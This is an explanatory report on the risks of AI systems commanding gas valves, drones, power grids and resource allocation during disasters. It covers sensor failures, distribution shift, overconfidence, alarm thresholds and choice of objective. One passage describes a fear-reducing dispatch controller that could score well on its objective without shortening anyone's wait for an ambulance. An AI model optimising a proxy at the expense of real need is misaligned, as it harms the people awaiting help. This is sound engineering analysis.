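# Risks of AI Control over Connected Devices and Physical Infrastructure in Emergencies

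## What it means for an AI to control devices in an emergency

An AI controller is an AI system whose outputs become commands to physical devices, whether or not a person approves them first. Many of these are Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are physical objects with a sensor or an actuator that an operator reaches over a network, such as thermostats, pumps, drones and sirens. An actuator is the part that changes the physical world, such as a valve, a motor or a switch. Engineers have used automatic controls on such equipment for decades, mostly with simple rules. Interest in using AI instead has grown because a disaster produces more readings than people can study and requires more decisions than they can make in time. The danger comes from the link to the actuator, because an error that would otherwise only put wrong information on a screen can close a valve or cut power to a district.

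Suppose an earthquake strikes a city whose AI controller can dispatch drones, close gas valves and cut electricity to whole districts. Within minutes, the controller has readings from thousands of sensors and must use them to decide which blocks lose gas, which streets the drones fly to first and which neighbourhoods lose power to keep the rest of the grid running. No city appears to run such a system in late 2026. Tokyo's gas system comes close. It relies on fixed rules, a statistical formula and remote control by staff, so it is an analogy for AI control rather than an example, but it involves every step of the job.

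### The control loop

Control engineers break the job into a loop: sensing, estimating, deciding, commanding and checking.

Tokyo Gas Network, which supplies about 12 million households, detects earthquakes with seismometers in each of its some 4,000 district governors, the regulators that feed gas into low-pressure pipes. The readings reach the control centre within five minutes, according to JST's *Preparing for major earthquakes that threaten the capital* (2026).

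The company has readings from 4,000 points and has to estimate the damage to the pipes between them. Its software, SUPREME, interpolates the shaking over squares 50 metres wide, combines it with data on soil and pipe type, and calculates the likely number of breaks in each square and then in each block. *Result of SUPREME(Super-dense real time monitoring Earthquake system for city gas supply)* (Norito and Inomata, 2012) compares the estimate with the damage from the March 2011 earthquake. In the districts that kept their gas, SUPREME estimated 46 breaks in main and branch pipes, and there were actually 61. The company regards this as a close match. The estimate is probably accurate enough to rank blocks by damage, but not to tell a crew which street is leaking. The formula is also based on damage from only one earlier earthquake, at Kobe in 1995.

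If the seismometer that represents a block reads 60 kine (centimetres per second) or more, the control centre sends a shutoff command to every governor in the block at once. A shutdown took 40 hours when staff drove to the sites, and JST says it now takes ten minutes.

People tend to forget to check whether an action had its intended effect, and the 2011 earthquake shows why this step matters. Fourteen gas governors closed in response to their own sensors' readings, but at eleven of them gas kept flowing to customers because neighbouring governors fed the same pipes. Tokyo Gas wanted that backup, but a controller that treated "valve closed" as "gas off" would have been wrong in eleven of the fourteen cases. A controller can confirm the effect of its action only by measuring the physical result, which here is the pressure in the pipes.

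### Three levels of authority

An AI can advise an operator, who decides what to do and gives the command by hand. It can also prepare a command and send it once a person approves, or act without a person's approval.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, uses a slightly different scale. Under "human-in-the-loop" control, nothing happens until a person chooses to act on the AI's output, which covers both advice and approval. Under "human-on-the-loop" control, the AI acts within set bounds while a supervisor watches and can override it. Under "human-out-of-the-loop" control, nobody routinely watches the AI. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems both act alone, because they send commands before anyone has looked at them.

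Assigning a level of autonomy to each command is more useful than assigning one to a whole system. In Tokyo, a household gas meter closes by itself when it detects shaking above 200 gal, about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. A gas-pressure governor closes by itself at 40 to 60 kine (centimetres per second). Shutting off gas to a whole block goes through the control centre. The imagined city's AI could follow the same pattern by launching a camera drone on its own, asking before closing gas valves, and only advising on power cuts.

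SAPEA notes that an approval step protects people only as far as the approver can understand and question what the AI proposes. An operator facing dozens of requests a minute can do little of either. SAPEA also found no evidence yet on which level of control suits which task in crisis management, so anyone assigning these levels today relies on judgement and on experience from other fields, such as weapons and automated driving.

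### Three kinds of controller

The word "AI" covers very different machinery, and the differences decide what kind of mistake to expect.

A fixed rule links a measured value to an action, such as closing the block at 60 kine. Engineers can read the rule, test it at its threshold and predict what it will do, but it doesn't help with dangers its authors left out.

A trained control model learns from past examples or practice in simulation until its outputs score well. It can combine many readings and learn relationships that nobody wrote down, as the driving software in a robotaxi does. Its weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

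A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps and calls tools, some of which can operate devices. It could read a dispatcher's note, a weather bulletin and a pump's manual, then issue a command that no programmer anticipated. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, point out in guidance to infrastructure operators that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. The same situation may therefore produce different commands, which makes testing harder.

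Sources disagree about what counts as AI. SAPEA excludes static rules that do not learn. The two cybersecurity agencies use a broader definition that includes ladder logic, the simple relay-style programs that run much industrial equipment. The narrower definition suits a study of AI risk better, since a threshold switch's record of safe operation is little evidence that a language model would be safe in the same position.

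The three kinds can also work together at different speeds. *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) proposes an architecture in which small agents on the devices complete a loop in milliseconds, agents on nearby servers coordinate groups of devices over seconds, and agents in the cloud take minutes or hours to plan for the whole system. Readings pass up through these layers, and goals and commands pass back down. The design has not been measured in a working system, but its division of labour is realistic because a large language model is too slow to respond in time to a falling grid frequency. An agent at the top can still do harm without controlling any device directly, because many fast controllers below will correctly carry out a bad goal it sets.

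### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes in power, water, transport and industry. Its failures differ from those of office computing because they can injure people, as in the examples CISA and ASD's ACSC give of dams, wastewater treatment and vehicle traffic. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue Model, which arranges the equipment in levels from the field device up to the business network. The table follows the agencies' version of the model and adds the imagined city.

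| Level | What sits there | In the earthquake example | Typical use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Seismometer, gas valve | Supplies data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The unit that closes the valve at a threshold | Small trained models that spot anomalies or hold a safe state |
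| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | The display for one gas block | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, systems that oversee a whole site | The gas control centre | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate computers | City administration, planning | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

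Trained models already work in the lower levels, mostly to predict and to warn. Language models mostly sit at the top and read what the lower levels send up. An agent that closed valves would need a path in the other direction, from the business network down to the field device, across boundaries that security engineers set up to stop exactly that kind of traffic. (The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems at all.)

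The AI in the earthquake example would also need links between the organisations that run gas, power and dispatch, and most cities have not built them. *IoT in Crisis Management* (Chin, 2023), a thesis by a Californian emergency manager, observes that the connected systems of utilities and public works departments usually remain separate from emergency operations centres.

### What is in use, and what is still on paper

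The automatic systems with the most authority in an emergency are also the simplest. The clearest example is load shedding, which involves no AI and means deliberately cutting power to some customers so that the rest of the grid stays up. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and relays disconnect customers in steps without human approval. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, treats this as a last resort. SERC, its regional counterpart in the south-eastern United States, requires schemes that can shed at least 30% of peak demand in three or more steps, with the first triggered between 59.3 and 59.5 hertz on a 60-hertz grid.

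Earthquake warnings on the US West Coast work in much the same way. The ShakeAlert network detects an earthquake near its source and sends a message that can arrive before the strong shaking. USGS's *ShakeAlert®* lists machines that can respond automatically: trains, lifts, cranes, fire-station doors and pipeline valves. Some already do. Grants Pass, Oregon, closes valves at its water reservoirs when it receives a warning, according to WaterISAC's *The Benefits of USGS’s Earthquake Early Warning System for Critical Infrastructure*. The Los Angeles commuter railway Metrolink has been able to slow or stop trains automatically since 2023, according to Passenger Transport's *Metrolink’s Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential*. California's emergency agency, Cal OES, has paid three fire districts to automate actions such as opening station doors. Its *California Earthquake Early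 Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) still lists valve closures and backup power among the aims of future pilot projects.

The distinction between rules and AI is less clear for thermostats. Utilities use demand response, reducing or shifting electricity use by signalling customers or their devices, and some combine thermostats, car chargers and home batteries into "virtual power plants". *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US government projection that these could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030, and argues that only recent AI can coordinate millions of small devices in real time. But a simple broadcast signal can turn down air conditioners on a hot afternoon, so a thermostat programme is not in itself evidence about AI.

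Grid control rooms have been cautious about adopting AI, and operators have preferred software that advises them. CSIS reports an international survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting.

Robotaxi stoppages during city power outages, or when remote staff fall behind, are the closest thing to a field test of AI control in an emergency. Trained models drive the cars on public streets with nobody at the wheel, and each company runs its cars as a fleet with shared software.

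Drone dispatch is the area that changed most in 2026. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone leaves a rooftop dock when an emergency call comes in and sends video ahead of the crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared more than 1,000 public safety agencies to fly beyond the pilot's sight between April 2025 and February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the previous seven years (DroneXL, 2026). A waiver only gives permission to fly, but programmes are following. Gatlinburg, Tennessee, flew about 120 missions between September and mid-November (Carey, *Tenn. FD, PD launch 'Drone as First Responder' program*, 2026). Tucson's police and fire departments expect their drones to reach the scene in two to three minutes (FireRescue1, *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls*, 2026).

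EFF, a digital rights group, describes a shift from human-operated drone flight to autonomous, AI-based flight, which is a fair description of parts of the flying. Motorola Solutions, which sells such systems, advertises drones that launch as soon as a dispatcher logs a high-priority call and use AI to steer around obstacles. But a retired officer who runs one of the programmes says in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that his drones follow a pre-programmed route. The usual payload is a camera, so a mistaken launch wastes a flight. Mistakes would be more serious with drones that drop water or retardant, which are still being tested. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that Aspen, Colorado, is the first place to try them and that their effectiveness is unproven.

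Language-model agents that control disaster equipment exist mainly in research proposals, such as that of Sevinç and colleagues. SAPEA classes satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established uses of AI in crisis management, and agentic AI for decision support as experimental. But in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI gradually to replace human labour in US infrastructure and to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

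### The case for automation

Some failures happen too fast for people to respond. On 28 April 2025, excessive voltage on the Spanish grid began to knock power plants offline. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the first major loss, of 355 megawatts near Granada, came at 12:32:57. Two larger losses followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Connecting more shunt reactors, which hold voltage down, could have helped, but operators in Spain switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

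Automation also saves labour. After a large earthquake, the crews who would drive between gas regulators are also needed to repair leaks, so cutting a 40-hour job to ten minutes frees them for repairs as well as reducing the risk of fire. Drones can also relieve police. One department told the FAA that it closes 24 to 25% of its emergency calls with a drone alone, and that drones arrive three to six minutes before officers. For earthquake warnings, Cal OES cites a 2016 estimate by Berkeley researchers that automatic protective actions could prevent half of all injuries. That figure is a projection, but it shows how much a few seconds may matter. A fair comparison of automatic and human control has to include the people harmed while waiting for a person to act.

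The argument from speed supports automation, which need not involve AI. Relays and threshold valves are faster than any language model and far easier to test. The Iberian blackout complicates this defence of simple rules, because automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal activated but could not stop the collapse. The scheme cuts demand when frequency falls, and cutting demand does not lower excessive voltage.

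A trained AI controller monitoring voltage and frequency together might have done better. But ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on past European failures would have had no example of it. Simulated failures could have filled part of that gap if they had included one like this. ENTSO-E recommends modernising the defence plans to account for fast voltage changes, and better rules may be enough for that. AI has more to offer over minutes and hours, when someone must combine thousands of readings, estimate damage and rank the places that need help.

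### What sets an emergency apart

SAPEA distinguishes an emergency, which is serious and urgent but regular enough for professionals to prepare for, from a crisis, in which people must respond to a severe threat under deep uncertainty. The same earthquake can be an emergency that responders have practised for in one district and a crisis in the next. The distinction matters because SAPEA finds that AI performs best on frequent, well-recorded hazards such as floods and wildfires, and worst on new situations with little training data. SAPEA also warns that models may be overconfident when conditions differ from their training data, which is when an operator most needs to know that the output is uncertain.

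A disaster also causes common-cause failure, in which many devices fail at once for one shared reason. Backup plans often assume that only one pump or line will fail while the others keep working. When the 2011 earthquake cut off gas in Hitachi, electricity and water were out as well. The network that carries readings and commands may fail too. Such networks need constant maintenance even in normal times. About 30% of California's seismic stations require some each month, according to Cal OES. During a disaster, an AI controller could therefore be making its largest decisions when it has the least information, without knowing whether its commands arrive.

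Resources run short in an emergency. On an ordinary day, a dispatcher can send a crew to every call, and a poor choice delays help by a few minutes. After an earthquake, sending a crew to one street leaves another without one, and choosing between them involves values as well as predictions. SAPEA holds that an AI should not make such trade-offs at all.

Many commands are much easier to give than to undo. In 2011, a single automatic valve cut off gas to 588 homes in three districts. Pressure readings there showed no broken pipes, and gas returned the same day. But the pipes under Hitachi's roads had 30 breaks, and restoring gas to its 30,008 homes took 3,052 people about a week.

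## Sensor data in a disaster and the decision to act on an alarm

A controller that shuts off gas to 30,000 homes after an earthquake relies on equipment that the earthquake has also shaken. Attackers can falsify readings, but readings that no one has tampered with can also mislead the controller. Many sensors can fail at once, the worst-hit places can stop reporting, data can arrive late, and models trained on past disasters can be inaccurate for new ones. Someone still has to decide, usually in advance, how likely the danger must be before the controller acts.

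### Sensors that fail together

Engineers often guard against a faulty sensor by requiring several sensors to agree. The ShakeAlert earthquake network needs detections from at least four stations, according to *Rapid earthquake magnitude classification via P-wave strains* (Sawi, McGuire and colleagues, 2026). If each station gave a false reading in one minute out of 1,000, and the faults were independent, four given stations would all give false readings in the same minute about once in two million years. Most of that protection disappears if the stations share a power supply, data link or software, because one fault can then produce all four false readings.

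On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Five seismometers had sent readings that looked like an earthquake. The preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces three of the false readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres. The fourth came from a broken seismometer and the fifth from local noise in a town. The five readings therefore had only three independent causes, fewer than the four detections the network requires. The software's safeguards against such signals also failed. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, adds that a faulty power system at one station contributed.

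ShakeAlert mainly locates an earthquake, estimates its size and uses an equation to estimate the shaking, so the case is better treated as an analogy from simpler automation, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists the alert as an AI failure. A trained model might have recognised a broken data link, but probably only if its training data had included examples of one.

### Silence and delay

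Missing readings can hide damage. Suppose the strongest shaking in the imagined city cuts power to every sensor in one district, while sensors in neighbouring districts report broken pipes. A controller that ranks districts by the number of damage reports will put that district last. It will also underestimate the damage there if it fills the gap with the last values received, which date from before the earthquake, or with an average of the surviving sensors, which are in less damaged places. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a reading is missing depends on what it would have shown. If every sensor regularly signals that it is working, the controller can at least mark a silent district as unknown and send a drone to look.

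Satellites have the same weakness. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, an image model from NASA and IBM, on 19 floods that were not in its flood training data. It did poorly on tropical cyclones, partly because the storm's own clouds hid the flooded ground. The software needed less than a minute per flood, but the images typically became available two to three days after the satellite took them. A controller that used such a map to place pumps would be responding to where the water was days earlier. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, but their images are harder to compare with ordinary photographs taken before the disaster.

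Sparse sensor coverage can also lead a warning system to overestimate a danger. In 2021, people across Northern California received phone alerts for a magnitude 6 earthquake at Truckee that turned out to be a magnitude 4.7. Scientists blamed the error partly on the earthquake's location at the edge of the sensor network, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*.

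### Models that meet a new disaster

Distribution shift can cause a trained model to make errors even when the data are complete and arrive on time. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. The damage can look different, as a burnt house looks different from one that has lost its roof, and the share of damaged buildings can change.

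Both shifts occurred in the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, an open contest in mapping building damage from satellite images. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) describes its two rounds. In the first, the models were tested on new images from the 14 disasters they had been trained on. In the second, they were tested on images of a wildfire in California, which had destroyed 65% of the buildings in the test images, and a hurricane in Jamaica, which had left 55% damaged but standing.

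The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model finds each building, traces its outline and labels it intact, damaged or destroyed. The team with the best first-round score, 0.513, scored only 0.069 on the new disasters in the second round. A different team had the best second-round score, 0.182. The scoring is strict, so a map with a low score can still be useful, but the scores of the leading first-round teams fell by 70 to 86%.

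The contest also shows how hard it is to choose a model in advance. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35, so a city that bought the model that ranked first on past disasters could easily have ended up with one of the weaker models on the next. *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced the underlying dataset, points out that no labelled examples from a new disaster are available when the model has to be chosen. The most sophisticated model may not be the safest choice. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), the model that did best on familiar disasters generalised poorly to unseen ones, where a simpler two-step method did best.

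These drops may occur partly because models learn shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) tested whether four image models could tell if a satellite tile contained any damaged building, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. When the models were tested on a disaster excluded from training, their average score fell from 0.807 to 0.638 on one dataset and from 0.818 to 0.568 on another. On the second dataset, a classifier given only the number of buildings in each tile, and no image, scored 0.653. Images from before the disaster alone worked about as well as before-and-after pairs.

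The image models may have been relying on the number of buildings in a tile, though these results don't prove it, and a tile with more buildings has more chances to contain a damaged one. If a model did rely on this shortcut, crews would be sent to dense districts regardless of what had happened there. Retraining the last stage of the models on the known disasters raised the two scores only slightly, to 0.664 and 0.594 at best.

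Flood maps show a similar drop, with more variation. Researchers usually score them by overlap, the area that both the model and a reference map mark as flooded divided by the area that either marks. Prithvi-EO-2.0 scored 0.83 on its standard benchmark and averaged 0.46 on the 19 new floods. It scored 0.04 in built-up areas, so a controller using it would have had almost no usable flood map where most people live. Some of the apparent error arises because the reference maps use different definitions of a flood. Kolluru and colleagues also cite a re-evaluation of Google's flood forecasts that used thresholds based on observations rather than on a model. Under those thresholds, the forecasts missed more than 90% of extreme floods.

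Training on the right places can help a great deal. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026) reports tests of a model that mapped each of 14 hand-labelled urban floods after training on the other 13. The average overlap was 77.3%, but it ranged from 45.7% in Beira to 91.6% in Khartoum, so an operator facing a new flood would not know how much overlap to expect.

Ordinary software errors can do as much damage as distribution shift. When Kolluru and colleagues first compared their map of a Brazilian flood with a reference map, 4.9% of the area it marked as flooded matched. After they corrected misaligned grids, mismatched dates and inconsistent definitions, the figure rose to 82%. They could make those corrections after the flood by checking against the reference map, but an emergency controller would have to work correctly the first time.

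All of these tests are direct evidence about AI, but only about how it reads a disaster. None of the models controlled a device.

### Confidence that stays high

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are right.

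Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the calibration of 16 image models on satellite scenes with artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Confidence fell much less, leaving an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 32 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Models trained on satellite images became more overconfident than models trained on everyday photographs.

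This undermines the popular safeguard of letting the AI handle high-confidence cases and passing the rest to a person. Many wrong answers came with high confidence, so they would never have reached the person. Two standard corrections did not solve the problem. A third roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The scenes were ordinary land cover and the cloud was simulated, so the exact figures don't carry over to a real disaster. A controller's designers should still assume that its confidence will be too high in unusual conditions unless they have tested it in them.

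### When acting on an alarm pays

The cost-loss rule tells an operator how likely a danger must be before acting is worthwhile. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting avoids, and p the probability that the danger is real. Acting costs C every time and saves L only when the danger is real, which comes to pL on average. It therefore pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

Suppose that shutting off the gas in the imagined city costs $5 million and avoids $200 million in fire losses. The threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%.

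The probability p depends on how rare earthquakes are as well as on how good the detector is. Say a damaging earthquake comes once in 3,650 days and the detector catches 99% of them. That gives 0.99/3,650, or about 0.00027 real alarms a day. If the detector also gives one false alarm per 1,000 days, or 0.001 a day, the chance that any one alarm is real is

0.00027 / (0.00027 + 0.001) ≈ 21%

Shutting off the gas at every alarm is right by a wide margin, even though nearly four in five alarms are false. If there is a false alarm every ten days, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 0.3%, and shutting off the gas is the wrong choice. The two choices break even at about one false alarm every 95 days.

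| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Cost of shutoffs over ten years | Fire losses avoided over ten years | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 1,000 days | 21% | $23 million | $198 million | Gain of $175 million |
| One per 95 days | 2.5% | $197 million | $198 million | About even |
| One per 10 days | 0.3% | $1,830 million | $198 million | Loss of $1,632 million |

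The detector catches 99% of earthquakes in every row, so a buyer can't decide whether to connect an alarm to a valve from the vendor's detection rate alone. The buyer also needs the false-alarm rate, measured over a period long enough to include storms, blackouts and broken data links.

The rule depends on accurate estimates. With a threshold as low as 2.5%, the dangerous mistake is being wrongly confident that there is no damage. If a model puts the chance of fire at 1% when it is really 10%, the controller will leave the gas on. The harm from a shutoff can also change. Restoring gas takes crews who may be needed elsewhere, and a third false shutoff in one winter would probably damage public trust more than the first. A single dollar figure also doesn't show who is harmed, and the people who lose their heating may not be the ones whose houses would have burned.

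### Earthquake warnings as a test of the rule

Earthquake early warning is a good test case because machines already act on it and nobody has time to approve each alert, so operators have to set the threshold for acting beforehand. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found that even a system that knew an earthquake's size and location perfectly from the start would make many mistakes, because the shaking at any one site typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about two.

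If a machine suffers damage at 10% of the acceleration of gravity, the chance of damaging shaking is about 84% when the forecast for its site is 20%, and still about 16% when the forecast is 5%. If the operator uses the gas example's threshold of a 2.5% chance, the same distribution implies acting on a forecast of only about 2.6% of gravity, roughly a quarter of the damaging level. This agrees with the paper's main recommendation, that users who can tolerate false alarms should act on forecasts well below the level that causes damage. Waiting until the forecast reaches the damaging level leads to many misses. In a simulation of ten million earthquakes, with a damage level of 20% of gravity, the ideal system missed 63% of the cases that mattered and gave a correct alert in only 25%.

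Between January 2021 and February 2024, ShakeAlert estimated that ten Californian earthquakes were magnitude 5.4 or above. Only three were that large, but ShakeAlert didn't miss any earthquakes of that size. Sawi and colleagues compare it with their own machine-learning classifier, which uses the first four seconds of ground strain. When the classifier classified an earthquake as large, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 30% for ShakeAlert, but the classifier detected only 81% of the large earthquakes.

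ShakeAlert can be the better choice under the cost-loss rule, even though the classifier appears to have higher precision. If each large earthquake causes the same loss unless someone acts, ShakeAlert's users act ten times over three large earthquakes and avoid three losses. At the classifier's rates, users would act about three times and avoid 2.4 losses on average. ShakeAlert is then the better choice whenever acting costs less than about 8% of the loss it avoids, as in the gas example. This is only an illustration, since the two systems used different data and three earthquakes is a very small sample. The classifier's results are direct evidence about a trained model, but they come only from an offline test.

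People and organizations can reasonably set different thresholds for acting on the same earthquake warning. Ducking under a table takes little effort, so phones give warnings even for weak shaking. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that this is why people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts in June 2026 for a distant earthquake they barely felt. BART, the Bay Area's commuter railway, automatically slows its trains only when it expects an intensity above IV (light shaking). Trains slow from as much as 70 miles an hour to about 27, and return to normal speed within minutes if the earthquake proves small. Delays are longer when the tracks need inspection. Hoodline's *East Bay quake jolts commute as BART slows systemwide* (2026) reports that BART told passengers to expect delays of up to 20 minutes after an earthquake in February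 2026, a minor inconvenience for reducing the risk of a derailment.

The false Nevada alert could have tested these automatic actions, but it seems to have reached only phones. USGS lists deliveries through the federal emergency alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems, and press accounts mention no train, valve or door that responded. Weak predicted shaking probably explains the lack of response. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) predicted intensity V in Carson City, IV in Reno and only III in Sacramento, which is closer to the supposed earthquake than BART's tracks are. The same malfunction among sensors near Oakland might well have slowed the trains.

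ShakeAlert's false earthquake warning involved no human decision, unlike the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, which a person sent by mistake. It was the network's first warning of an earthquake that did not exist, after more than 170 real alerts since 2019, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. The false alarm also left the network with fewer sensors for a time, because operators disconnected some Nevada stations afterward, as Graff reports.

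An operator can also wait. In August 2026, a private warning network in Sichuan, China, announced a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake had begun. Its estimate fell to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic. But damaging waves travel about 3.5 kilometres a second, so in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake the shaking would have spread another seven kilometres before anyone received a warning.

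Those seconds matter more for some devices than for others. A train has to brake before the shaking arrives, and it can speed up again if the next estimate is lower. Closing a gas valve early helps less, because a pipe leaks only after the shaking has broken it. Reopening the valve may also take a crew. Tokyo's gas governors close in response to shaking they measure themselves, which avoids the forecast error.

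## How an AI allocates scarce resources and how the allocation goes wrong

Once a controller has estimated the damage, it has to divide up the city's remaining generators, crews, pumps and electricity. Engineers usually treat this as an optimisation problem, so someone has to define a good outcome as a number. Many bad allocations start with that definition. A controller can find the best answer to the problem its designers wrote and still leave the wrong people without help, because the number is a poor measure of need or the designers left something out.

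### Three objectives for one generator

An optimisation problem consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are the choices open to the controller, the objective is the number it tries to make as small or as large as possible, and the constraints are the limits it has to respect. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, write the general form as

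minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

Here x is the list of decisions and f is the objective. Each g is a limit the plan must not exceed, such as the supply of generators, and each h is a quantity it must match exactly.

Suppose the imagined city has one mobile generator left and three sites whose batteries will last four more hours. Let xᵢ be 1 if site i gets the generator and 0 if it doesn't. The supply limit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. If driving to site i and connecting the generator takes tᵢ hours, the time limit is tᵢxᵢ ≤ 4. Assume the truck can reach any site in time and that power removes the risk completely.

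| Site | People | Risk of death for each person without power | Expected deaths without power | Objective that sends the generator here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School used as a shelter | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | Most people served |
| Care home | 120 | 4% | 4.8 | Least expected loss of life |
| Clinic with ventilator patients | 3 | 60% | 1.8 | Worst-off served first |

Each of the three answers is optimal for its own objective. Counting people gives a phone charger in the shelter the same weight as a ventilator. Putting the worst-off first protects the patients in the most danger, but results in three more expected deaths than sending the generator to the care home. People are divided on whether that trade-off is acceptable.

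Minimising expected deaths relies most heavily on estimates, although it sounds like the least controversial objective. If the risk in the shelter is 0.6% instead of 0.1%, the shelter has 5.4 expected deaths and should get the generator. If the risk in the care home is below 1.5%, the clinic should get it. Nobody can estimate risks that precisely on the night of an earthquake. The limits also affect the choice. If a blocked road puts the care home five hours away, the generator should go to the clinic under the same objective.

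Researchers in disaster logistics have used all of these aims in some form. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) reviews work on cost and efficiency, on matching supply to uncertain demand and, most recently, on equity, but notes that few papers make equity the explicit objective.

Other objectives can lead further from what people need. The controller in *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed to reduce community fear. In a mathematical model of Hurricane Harvey, it reduced fear by about 70%, and its most effective tool was messaging to counter misinformation. Physical capacity limited ambulance availability, so changing the objective's weights could not increase it. A controller like this could score well by reducing fear without reducing the number of people waiting for an ambulance.

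### Solvers, trained policies and language models

A classical solver searches the permitted plans systematically. For many kinds of problem, it can prove that no permitted plan scores better than the one it found, and it can report when no plan satisfies all the limits. But its plan is based on conditions at the start of the run, and in a disaster roads close while the trucks are moving. *A Game-Theoretic Spatio-Temporal Reinforcement Learning Framework for Collaborative Public Resource Allocation* (2025) notes that exact methods work best in static settings. Operators can rerun a solver as conditions change if each run is quick.

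In reinforcement learning, a program usually practises in a simulator, receives a reward after each action and gradually improves its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action. It tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Such a policy can learn to hold an ambulance back for calls that are likely to come in the next hour. A solver can do this as well, but only if someone has modelled the future calls. The drawback of a learned policy is that nothing guarantees it will respect the limits, or come close to the best plan, in a situation it never practised.

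Two reinforcement-learning systems can also perform very differently on the same task. *OPTIC-ER* (2025) compares two emergency dispatchers, trained under identical conditions, with the rule of sending the nearest unit. The dispatcher with an attention mechanism, which helps a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made the best choice every time. The nearest-unit rule did so in 62.94% of cases, with an average delay of 17 minutes, and the standard dispatcher in only 2.54%, with an average delay of 53 minutes. The attention-based dispatcher's perfect score may only mean that the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

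Real deployments are harder to find. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a reinforcement-learning system called Eva allocated scarce tests at 40 entry points on the Greek border, according to *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026). This is direct evidence that AI can ration scarce supplies in an emergency. Each decision had fairly low stakes, though, because a poorly placed test does less harm than cutting power to the wrong district.

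Sevinç and colleagues contrast older connected systems, which plan by optimisation or reinforcement learning, with language-model agents, which break a goal into tasks and revise the plan as they go. This flexibility doesn't make the agents reliable at dividing a budget.

Guo and Bereyhi tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on resource allocation. The main task was to divide a fixed amount of power among radio channels to carry the most data. Each unit of power added to a channel helps less than the previous unit, much as a tenth pump helps a flooded street less than the first. A standard algorithm solves the problem exactly in milliseconds, while the language models needed seconds or longer.

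With 90 channels and one attempt, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time. Gemini gave valid answers more than half the time up to 170 channels, but found no optimal answers at 190 or more. On smaller problems, the models often went slightly over budget. On larger ones, they mostly returned a list with the wrong number of entries. In a disaster, one missing entry in an unlabelled list of district shares could give every later district its neighbour's share.

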